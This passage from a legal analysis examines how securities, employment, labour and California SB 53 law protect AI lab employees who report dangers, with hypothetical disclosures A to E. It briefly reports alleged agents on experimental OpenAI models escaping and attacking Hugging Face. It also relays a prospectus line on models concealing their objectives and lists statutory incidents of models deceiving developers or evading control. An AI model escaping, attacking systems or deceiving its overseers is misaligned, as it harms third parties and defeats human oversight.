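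On 1 August, after two calls between their staffs, Grassley wrote to Altman and requested answers within two weeks. He asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The number of requests would be hard to interpret, because an employee with something serious to report might be the least willing to ask.

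Legal Dive reported that OpenAI's spokesperson told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to make protected disclosures and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Removing those terms addressed only the first allegation. Luskin wrote in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (2025) that OpenAI claimed to have since corrected the agreements. She had been a contact on the law firm's press release, so she had no obvious reason to flatter the company, but she was only relaying its claim.

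The SEC would not confirm that it had received a complaint. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have charged OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC can close an investigation without announcing it, so the lack of a charge is only weak evidence that the contracts were lawful.

### The argument from investor deception

The complaint was mainly about OpenAI's contracts. To protect a warning about a dangerous model, an employee needs a longer argument:

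1. Securities fraud law applies to any company that sells shares, including a private one.
2. A lab's claims about safety can matter to investors.
3. A false claim about safety testing can therefore be a securities violation.
4. An employee may report that possible violation to the SEC, and the lab may not impede the report.

The first premise is secure because the ban on misleading investors applies whether a company raises money publicly or privately, as PYMNTS's *SEC Investigates Whether Sam Altman’s Politicking Misled OpenAI Investors* notes. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false or exaggerated claims, including claims about what its technology could do. Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) relayed a report that the SEC was also looking at OpenAI and studying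 Altman's internal communications around his brief removal as chief executive in November 2023.

The second premise depends on materiality. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

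Catastrophic risk fits this test awkwardly. Most of the victims would own no shares in the lab, and shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A danger that is enormous for the public can therefore be fairly small for an investor, especially if it is unlikely to occur before the investor sells.

Labs' own statements to investors make it hard for them to argue that a safety problem, such as a failed safety test, is irrelevant to those investors. In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for its first public share sale. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages to risk factors and warned that a serious safety incident at any frontier lab could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026)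 quotes a further warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

The third premise holds only for fairly specific claims. Courts usually treat a statement like "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead a reasonable investor. A claim that a model stayed below a stated danger threshold is much easier to prove false. The SEC must also show some fault. Its main antifraud rule requires at least recklessness, but negligence is enough for certain other charges.

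A recent lawsuit against OpenAI shows what such a claim might look like. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such agents under strict control and constant oversight, when in fact it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. California sued under state law on unfair competition and public nuisance. If the allegations are true and OpenAI gave investors the same assurances, an employee who knew about the earlier signs would have had a strong case to take to the SEC.

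A safety researcher at a private company sees the test results but may have trouble comparing them with what executives told investors, because the company's pitch to investors is usually confidential. At a listed company, much of the necessary evidence is in public filings.

The fourth premise needs less proof than the third because the rule covers a "possible" violation, and a report can be protected even if the employee turns out to be wrong. The rule does not specify how many confidential documents an employee may take to support a report, but courts have tended to ask whether the employee took only what the report reasonably required.

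### When the company never denied the danger

Securities law does not make companies reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud provision against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. The rules for a public offering are stricter and require the prospectus to describe the material risks.

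Suppose that a lab's tests show that a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Whether an employee has a securities violation to report depends on what the lab told investors:

- If it told them that the model had passed those tests, the employee can report a false statement.
- If it is a private lab and made no claims about the danger or its testing, there is probably no violation.
- If it warned that a model might someday provide such help, although it knew that one already could, the warning may be a half-truth. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a similar claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose filings had treated privacy failures as a future risk after it had discovered one.
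- If it described the results accurately, investors were not deceived.

Frank disclosure can therefore leave an employee with less to report. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. An employee who reported only this to the SEC would be repeating what the company had already told investors. The employee would need something more specific, such as a test result that contradicted another part of the filing.

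The whistleblowers' letter cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and argued that every federal agency, including the SEC, was responsible for mitigating AI risks. This gave the SEC a reason to take an interest, but an executive order could not make a danger a securities violation, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the current SEC's enforcement chief has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly to investors. The agency would have to go considerably further to police claims about mass-casualty risks.

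### Protection against being fired

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, which is separate from Rule 21F-17, offers a fired employee reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court limited it in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, alleged that the company fired him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and the Court ruled unanimously that the statute did not protect him because it defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC.

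OpenAI's policy asks employees to raise safety concerns internally, and many conscientious staff would do so anyway. Under *Digital Realty*, they have no Dodd-Frank claim if a private lab fires them before they write to the SEC, which is a good reason to file early. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports Kohn's view that the safest route for AI safety concerns is an anonymous filing with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. However, filing anonymously does not make the danger itself a securities violation.

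For staff at public companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 fills much of this gap. It protects employees who report to a supervisor, a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency, or Congress, even if they haven't contacted the SEC. They must reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of an SEC rule, shareholder fraud, or mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. They normally have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, a deadline Somers had missed. The Act also bars employers from making staff waive these rights or agree in advance to arbitrate them. By contrast, federal appeals courts have let employers send Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, and the OpenAI release required arbitration of disputes.

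The reference to wire fraud could matter at an AI lab because at least one federal appeals court has held that the victims of such fraud need not be shareholders. An employee might be protected for reporting that a listed lab lied to business customers about its safeguards, even if investors knew the truth.

Sarbanes-Oxley also covers some private firms, because the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it protects employees of a public company's contractors. The ruling probably protects employees of an outside testing firm who report fraud by a listed lab that hired the firm to test its models. It is less likely to protect OpenAI employees, even though OpenAI does business with listed companies such as Microsoft. Lower courts have generally required that the fraud involve the public company or the contractor's work for it, and deceiving OpenAI's own investors would usually involve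 neither.

### Which labs are public companies

In January 2026, two whistleblower lawyers wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley might protect staff at publicly traded companies with AI products (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, 2026). The law now covers many more frontier lab employees because SpaceX, the parent company of the AI lab xAI, went public in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and Anthropic followed on 19 November (Associated Press, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

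OpenAI is still private, and Altman said in September that its listing had moved to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors, so the ban on misleading investors already matters.

| Lab | Status in early December 2026 | Does Sarbanes-Oxley cover US employees? |
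|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Owned by Alphabet, a listed company | Yes, through the parent |
| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | Yes, if SpaceX's accounts include it |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private | Generally not until it lists |

The table is limited to US employees because courts have generally not applied this part of the Act to people who work abroad.

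Whether an employee has a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley can depend on when the company lists its shares. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to its leadership. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Kim had repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, including the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction. SpaceX was still nine months from listing, and Kim sued under California law. Sarbanes-Oxley might not have protected him even after the listing, because the complaints he describes were about future harm to the public rather than fraud.

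### What this means for the example disclosures

Rule 21F-17 covers disclosure A, the report to the SEC about misled investors, at both listed and private labs. Dodd-Frank also protects the employee from retaliation if they report in writing before the lab acts against them and reasonably believe a violation may have occurred. At Anthropic, Sarbanes-Oxley would also protect an employee who first took the concern to a manager.

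Even a successful report might not make the model safer. The SEC can punish a lab for deceiving investors and pass information to the Justice Department, but it has no general power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. A lab that told investors the truth about the danger could go ahead with the model without violating securities law.

Rule 21F-17 does not cover Disclosure B. At a listed lab, Sarbanes-Oxley would allow the disclosure to go to another federal agency, but the employee still has no fraud to report. B would resemble A only if the employee found a false or misleading statement to investors. A warning to the SEC that the model might kill people would not by itself be enough.

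C, D and E also fall outside the rule because none of them goes to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley does not generally protect such disclosures either. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had taken their concerns to a newspaper.

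## Laws passed after #MeToo and labour law on workplace speech

Unlike securities law, which protects reports to particular agencies, the laws passed after #MeToo protect speech about particular subjects, such as sexual harassment. They mostly let people discuss those subjects with anyone, including the press, but don't protect disclosures about other subjects.

#MeToo took off in October 2017, after women accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein of harassment and assault and reporters found that confidential settlements had kept earlier accusers quiet for decades. Fourteen states restricted or voided such gag clauses between 2018 and 2022, according to *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026). California's laws matter most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered there and because the laws cover more than harassment. Employers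 generally can't avoid these laws by writing another state's law into the contract of someone who works mainly in California.

### California's rules for hiring, settling and leaving

People sign gag clauses at several points in a job, and California has regulated them one point at a time. Senate Bill 820, passed in 2018, covers settlements. Since January 2019, it has voided settlement clauses that bar someone from disclosing the facts behind a claim of sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination, if that person has already filed a lawsuit or an administrative complaint. The parties may still keep the sum secret, and claimants may ask for terms that hide their identity.

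A companion bill, SB 1300, prohibits employers from making hiring, continued employment, a raise or a bonus conditional on signing a document that denies employees the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace.

These bills left a gap for people who signed an NDA when their employment ended. Ifeoma Ozoma, who left Pinterest in 2020 and broke an NDA to accuse the company of race and sex discrimination, campaigned to close it. Her campaign led to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 331* (2021), often called the Silenced No More Act. For agreements made since January 2022, it extends the settlement rule to all workplace harassment and discrimination. It also bars employers from using separation agreements to prohibit disclosure of unlawful acts in the workplace.

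SB 331 also requires any clause in these agreements that restricts what someone can disclose about workplace conditions to state that nothing in the agreement prevents them from discussing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". The clause must give harassment and discrimination as examples, along with "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". The employer must also tell departing staff that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's 2024 exit release lapsed after seven days, which is about the legal minimum in a week without a public holiday.

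A clause that breaks the rule for separation agreements is void, and including one is an unlawful employment practice. The state's Civil Rights Department can therefore pursue the employer, and so can the employee after filing a complaint with the department.

Employers may still protect trade secrets and certain other confidential information. The rules on employment and separation agreements also do not cover negotiated settlements of discrimination or harassment claims, even claims the employee raised only through the company's internal complaint process. The settlement rule applies only once someone has filed with a court or an agency, so an employee who complains only to HR can still sign away the right to speak in a negotiated settlement.

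### Other states and Congress

Other legislatures chose different subjects and remedies:

| Law | Subject | Clauses covered | Effect on the clause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 820 (2018) | Sexual assault, harassment and discrimination | Settlements of filed claims, from 2019 | Void | A defence if the employer sues |
| California SB 331 (2021) | Conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful | Separation agreements, from 2022 | Void and prohibited; required wording | State action or a private lawsuit |
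| New York General Obligations Law 5-336 | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Settlements, from 2018; employment contracts, from 2020 | Void unless conditions are met | The employer can lose its release from the claim |
| New Jersey S121 (2019) | Discrimination, harassment and retaliation | Employment contracts and settlements, from March 2019 | Unenforceable against the employee | Legal fees from an employer that tries to enforce it |
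| Illinois Workplace Transparency Act (2019) | The same, widened in 2026 to other breaches of employment law | Mainly terms the employer imposes, from 2020 | Void | Legal fees for an employee who defeats the clause |
| Washington Silenced No More Act (2022) | Discrimination, harassment, retaliation, wage violations, sexual assault, and breaches of a clear mandate of public policy | Nearly all agreements with workers, from June 2022 | Void and prohibited | At least $10,000 plus legal fees |
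| Federal Speak Out Act (2022) | Sexual harassment and assault | Clauses signed before a dispute | Unenforceable in court | A defence if the employer sues |
| Federal act on forced arbitration (2022) | Sexual harassment and assault | Arbitration clauses signed before a dispute | Invalid if the accuser chooses | The accuser can go to court |

New York allows a confidential settlement if the person complaining prefers one and has up to 21 days to consider it and seven more to change their mind. Since November 2023, the person's release of their legal claims has been unenforceable if the settlement would make them pay damages or forfeit the settlement money if they speak, so an employer that includes such a term can pay for a settlement and still face the lawsuit. The state's limits are weaker for clauses that people sign when hired. A clause that covers future discrimination claims is enforceable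 if it tells employees that they may still speak to the police, civil rights agencies and a lawyer, but it need not mention journalists.

New Jersey's law refers to clauses that conceal the details of a claim, so it was unclear whether it covered non-disparagement clauses. In *Savage v. Township of Neptune* (2024), the state's Supreme Court ruled that it does, based on what the clause would conceal rather than what the contract called it. Christine Savage, a former police sergeant, had settled a sex discrimination case and then described her treatment in a television interview. The township tried to enforce her promise not to disparage it.

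Illinois treats terms that an employer imposes differently from terms that the two sides negotiate. A clause covering harassment can be valid there if the employee actually bargained over it (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025, *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*).

Washington has the strongest remedy. Asking a worker to agree to a prohibited clause is itself a violation, and the worker can collect actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater. At $10,000 per agreement, Foot Locker would have owed the people who signed its 148 agreements $1.48 million, ten times the SEC's penalty.

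The federal laws are much narrower. The U.S. Speak Out Act makes gag clauses unenforceable in cases of alleged sexual harassment or assault, but only if the parties agreed to the clause "before the dispute arises". The law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) notes that the Act does not clearly define a dispute. Under any definition, the Act does not cover a settlement signed after the accusation. It leaves stronger state laws in place.

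Earlier in 2022 Congress passed the *Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act of 2021*, which lets someone who alleges sexual harassment or assault opt out of an arbitration agreement signed before the dispute. The Act does not directly affect gag clauses, but it allows the case to go to court, where filings and hearings are usually public. An employee in a dispute with OpenAI over a dangerous model would not have this choice, and the 2024 release would still require private arbitration.

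### Whether more people spoke

Researchers have better evidence on these laws than on Rule 21F-17, which took effect nationwide at once. With state laws, they can compare states that changed their rules with states that did not.

In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) analysed millions of reviews from Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers anonymously. They compared how reviews changed after the laws in California, New Jersey and Illinois with how they changed in other states over the same period. They also checked whether the change was larger in industries that use more NDAs. The share of workers bound by an NDA ranges from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services, according to the 2022 working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*.

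The main results appear in Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026):

- Average employer ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The part of the review about a firm's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the part about its good points stayed the same length.
- Reviewers became less likely to hide details about themselves. The working paper put this drop at about 20%.

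The working paper also reports signs that workers filed more complaints with the federal agencies that handle employment discrimination and workplace safety. Filing such a complaint is closer than posting a bad review to what a worried lab employee might do.

It would be odd for reviewers to start hiding less about themselves as workplaces became worse, so greater frankness is a likelier explanation for the lower ratings. Publicity is a more serious rival explanation. Sockin and colleagues attributed 20–30% of the change in ratings and concealment to news coverage of NDAs, which peaked around the time the laws passed. The Weinstein scandal had produced a similar but temporary drop in ratings more than a year earlier, with no change in the law. The same statute would probably have a smaller effect if it passed with little publicity.

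The evidence on press coverage bears more directly on disclosure D. Holstead and colleagues followed 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021 and found that those based in the same three states received about 0.24 more news articles per quarter after the laws, compared with an average of 3.9. Financial coverage did not change, and the increase came from other topics, including legal issues, crime and social responsibility. The coverage also became more negative. This fits laws that freed people to discuss misconduct but left trade secrets protected.

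Holstead and colleagues then searched the articles for signs that a journalist had spoken to an employee. These articles also increased, but only by 0.015 per company per quarter, or roughly one extra article per company every 17 years. The count includes anonymous sources, who may not have been employees. Only three states changed their laws, and the pandemic arrived weeks after the Illinois law took effect, so some other regional cause is also hard to rule out. The results support a small effect on what employees tell the press. The overall increase in non-financial news came from larger companies and those that already attracted attention, which is mildly encouraging for frontier labs.

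There is some evidence that the laws changed conduct as well as speech. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster after states limited NDAs.

But Chen and colleagues estimate, using LinkedIn data on more than 50,000 startups from 2014 to 2022, that the new laws led startups to hire about 8% fewer women in the states that passed them. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated firms, and the same startups did not cut their hiring of women in other states. Startups also promoted more women and lost more male managers. Chen and colleagues think that employers cut hiring where they saw the greatest legal risk, and their tests favour this explanation over women becoming less willing to apply. A lab that feared disclosures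 could similarly avoid applicants known for criticising AI safety practices, though nobody appears to have measured this.

### The price of silence

Critics of these laws argue that they weaken victims' bargaining position. Employers facing an accusation will often pay for secrecy. If the law forbids such deals, employers may offer less or fight the case, and victims who want privacy may have to endure publicity.

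The case for these laws is that gag clauses harm people outside the agreement. When a company pays a victim to stay silent, its next employee doesn't learn of the danger and has no say in the deal. Sockin and colleagues argue that this silence also harms job seekers, as well as better employers, which lose the chance to stand out.

Legislators tried to satisfy both sides. California lets claimants hide their own names and keep the amount secret, and New York allows confidentiality if the claimant prefers it. But an employer can make its best offer depend on that preference, so New York's condition may be easy to meet. California's settlement rule still lets an accuser sell silence about the facts before filing a claim. That protects the accuser's leverage, but it keeps the facts from people they might have warned. The studies above didn't measure settlement sums, so they don't show how much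 money victims lose.

The objection is weaker for OpenAI's exit papers. Kokotajlo had already earned the equity at stake, so the company was threatening to take it away rather than paying for his silence. Far more outsiders also have an interest in the information when the danger is a catastrophe.

### Severance agreements under labour law

Federal labour law offers another way to challenge a gag clause, whether or not the speech concerns harassment or illegal conduct. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, including in workplaces without a union (Thompson Coburn, 2026). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency with up to five members, decides cases under the Act.

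The leading case on severance agreements began at a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, which laid off eleven unionised staff in June 2020 and offered them severance pay. In return, they had to keep the agreement confidential and make no statement to staff or the public that could harm the hospital's image (*NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*, Sixth Circuit, 2024). In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that merely offering these terms was illegal, whether or not anyone signed or the hospital enforced them, because they required staff to give up Section 7 rights. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that the unlawful wording left "confidential information" undefined and set no time limit on the ban on disparagement. OpenAI's release also banned disparagement without a time limit.

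The Board thereby overturned two of its own decisions from 2020, under which, HR Dive reports, the mere offer of such an agreement had been lawful. The ruling has been under pressure ever since:

- In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital without deciding whether the new standard was right. The law firm Fredrikson concluded that the standard remained binding on the Board's judges.
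- In 2025 the Board's new acting General Counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew the guidance on enforcing the decision, as Perkins Coie's *Labor Law Today* (2026) records.
- On 3 March 2026 a judge applied it to Valley Radiology, according to CDF Labor Law's *Non-Disparagement Severance Clause Restrictions Persist In The Second Trump Administration, For Now* (2026). The company had offered to forgive the balance of a doctor's signing-bonus loan in exchange for a signature. The doctor never signed, but under *McLaren Macomb* the NLRB judge could rule against the company for the offer alone.
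- On 7 April the Board itself applied the standard in a case about Prime Communications. Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* explains that it lacked the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn precedent.

Republicans gained that third vote on 7 August, when the Senate confirmed two nominees (Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift*). The new majority first overturned a precedent on 23 September, but that case concerned workers' outbursts (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). As of early December 2026, *McLaren Macomb* still appears to stand.

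*McLaren Macomb* may not stand for long. The current NLRB General Counsel, Crystal Carey, put it on a list of precedents to challenge, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. In a brief in the Valley Radiology case, the General Counsel argues that the Board has wrongly treated vague restrictions as if they were explicit waivers of employees' rights. The General Counsel still maintains that Valley Radiology's non-disparagement clause was unlawful, and defends only its confidentiality clause. If the Board adopts this position, critics would keep some protection, but departing employees who wanted to disclose internal facts would lose more.

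Whatever happens to the precedent, the Act excludes independent contractors, managers who shape company policy, and supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. A researcher on a testing team is probably covered, but the head of that team probably isn't, even though they may have seen the full results and heard the decision to release the model anyway.

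The remedies are modest as well. An employee normally has six months to file a charge and can't sue the employer directly under the Act. The Board can order a company to withdraw a clause, reinstate an employee or pay lost wages, but it can't impose a fine.

### Whether a dangerous model is a working condition

Section 7 protects an AI safety complaint only if the complaint is connected to employees' interests as employees. The NLRB's lawyers applied this test to Microsoft's 2024 firing of two employees who had held a protest on its campus against its cloud contracts with the Israeli government. *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest did not aim to improve working conditions.

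The lawyers rejected two arguments that AI employees might also try. The first was that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and finances, and therefore its employees' pay. The lawyers found that link too weak, and a claim that a catastrophe would wipe out employees' equity would be hard to distinguish from it. The second was that the protest invitation linked to a petition that also asked for the safety of Palestinian, Arab, Muslim and allied employees. The lawyers found that an indirect link to a demand made months earlier was not enough. The email also relied on older decisions that exclude efforts to influence a company's product or general direction, and most AI safety complaints could fairly be described that way.

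The email is advice to a regional office, not a Board ruling. A labour lawyer at McCarter & English, quoted in the firm's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that another administration's Board could decide differently. But the exclusion of product decisions long predates the current administration. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over working conditions.

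Labour law can protect employees who raise a safety concern when the danger reaches them through their work. Law360's *Non-Work Political Advocacy Not Shielded By Labor Law* gives the example of a worker whom the Board considered protected in testifying before Congress for environmental safety laws that affected people handling toxic materials. A lab employee who handled pathogens to check a model's biology advice would be in a similar position. So might a group of testers who complained that impossible deadlines were forcing them to skip tests. An employee who fears that the finished model could kill members of the public has a weaker claim, even though the concern is graver, because the employee faces only the same risk as everyone else.

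The Right to Warn letter mixes the two kinds of concern. Its signatories acted together and asked for changes to their contracts and an end to retaliation, which are ordinary workplace demands. Under a Board decision that the current General Counsel wants overturned, improving working conditions need only be one of a group's aims for its action to be protected. The signatories who were still employed and were not supervisors therefore had a reasonable claim to protection for the letter, but that protection would not have covered publishing test results.

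Speech about working conditions can lose its legal protection if it includes confidential material. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes an employee whose social media post about working conditions included a password-protected link to confidential business discussions. The Board's lawyers concluded that the post lost its protection because of the link, since the employee could have reached colleagues without it. A former lab employee who gave a journalist a complaint about working conditions together with the test results, as in D, would run the same risk.

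Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions and, unlike federal labour law, has no general exclusion for supervisors. It does not permit employees to reveal trade secrets or other proprietary information. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), a state appeals court allowed workers to pursue claims that Google's confidentiality rules broke this and other California laws, rejecting the argument that federal labour law preempted the claims.

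### Disclosures D and E under California's wording

SB 331 gives employees of AI labs a better legal basis for speaking out than labour law does, because it protects speech about unlawful conduct of any kind. Employees need only "reasonable cause" to believe that the conduct is unlawful, and they are protected even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

As first described, D fails this test because the lab has broken no law. Under SB 331, a danger does not substitute for illegality, however serious it is.

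Suppose instead that the lab had told investors or customers that the model passed its safety tests. The former employee would have reasonable cause to suspect fraud or unfair competition. Rule 21F-17 would protect only a report to the SEC, but SB 331 may let the same person tell a newspaper. The lab would probably argue that deceiving investors is not an unlawful act "in the workplace" and that SB 331's rule is part of a statute about employment discrimination. The former employee could answer that the legislature defined unlawful acts in the workplace to include "any other conduct" reasonably believed to be unlawful. The definition favours the employee, but the lab's reading at least gives the words "in the workplace" some effect.

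The test results are a further problem because SB 331 lets an employer protect its "trade secrets, proprietary information, or confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts". The words "that does not involve unlawful acts" may limit all three categories or only the third. If they limit only the third, a lab can keep a trade secret confidential even when it is evidence of a crime. Guidance from the California Civil Rights Department (2022) doesn't settle the question, because it repeats the list in nearly the same form. The former employee would be safer telling the journalist that the model failed a test the company said it had passed than handing over the test itself. Trade secret law would still apply, because it does not depend on a contract.

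Washington's wording could help in the original version of D. Its law protects discussion of conduct that workers reasonably believe to be "against a clear mandate of public policy", a category separate from illegal discrimination, harassment and wage violations. Washington courts look for such a mandate in constitutions, statutes and earlier rulings. An employee there would have to identify a mandate that the release of a dangerous model conflicts with, even if the release does not strictly violate it. This would be hard to argue, and Washington also lets employers protect trade secrets.

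E reveals no secrets, but SB 331 still protects it poorly. A former employee who writes that a lab's safety culture is reckless, citing only news reports, is giving an opinion about conduct that may be legal. A non-disparagement clause with the wording SB 331 requires can still forbid this. Yet the same person could lawfully reveal confidential facts about harassment at the lab, or repeat a public accusation that the lab had defrauded investors.

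A drafting mistake might free the former employee in E to speak. If a non-disparagement clause restricts disclosures about workplace conditions and omits the required sentence, SB 331 makes "any provision in violation" unenforceable. Read literally, that covers the whole clause, including its ban on criticising lawful conduct. A court might instead strike out only the part that conceals unlawful acts. A lab can avoid the question by copying the required sentence from the statute into its contract.

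## California and New York law on reporting dangerous AI

California's Silenced No More Act covers conduct that an employee reasonably believes is unlawful, and securities law covers deception of investors. Neither protects an employee whose lab is doing something dangerous but legal, but other laws in California and New York can. California's is specific to AI developers, while New York's is a general whistleblower law that protects reports of danger in any industry. New York's law protects more people for disclosure B, the warning to an agency about a lawful danger.

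### Reports of illegal conduct in California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, bans retaliation against employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of federal, state or local law. It covers reports to any government agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. According to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations, the law also protects people whom the employer believes to be whistleblowers, even if they are not.

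Unlike Dodd-Frank, section 1102.5 protects employees who complain only to management. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the statute protects a report even if its recipient already knows about the violation. This ruling matters at a lab because managers have often seen the same test results as the employee who objects to them.

Under the section's text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer also may not "make, adopt, or enforce any rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents these reports. The list does not include contracts. A court would probably refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who had reported a crime to the police, and suing that person could count as retaliation. But an employee who read the statute would find no sentence that plainly overrides their NDA.

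Section 1102.5 exempts employers' rules for protecting trade secrets. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

Protection under both laws therefore depends on a violation. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the AI law research group LawAI, gives an example of the resulting gap. A lab's tests show that someone making a biological weapon could, with a little effort, get extremely effective help from a model, and the lab releases it anyway. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 would not protect a tester who warned the government.

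### Who may report a danger under SB 53

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have extra duties. In late January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. The true number is probably higher, since labs rarely publish how much computing power they use.

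SB 53 lets a "covered employee" report a catastrophic risk from the developer's work that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The employee can also report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, even if it involves no immediate danger.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

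- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if it leads to death, injury or property loss;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

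LawAI points out that a broad reading of SB 53's definition of who is protected could cover anyone who works on information security, because keeping intruders out reduces the risk of stolen weights. A narrow reading might cover only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, which favours the broad reading. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch, two researchers who work on AI whistleblowing, argue that the state's interpretation could make up for some of the law's weaknesses.

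Courts are unlikely to interpret the law as covering most contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the final amendment removed them. It also reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. A court would therefore find it hard to treat the exclusion of contractors as an oversight.

The definition does not mention former employees either, which could become important because OpenAI put its 2024 gag clauses in exit papers. A lab might argue that someone who has left is no longer "responsible" for any risk. The better answer is that a departing safety tester is still a covered employee when the lab offers the contract, but no court appears to have decided this.

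### Which dangers are catastrophic enough

SB 53 treats a foreseeable and material risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
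2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

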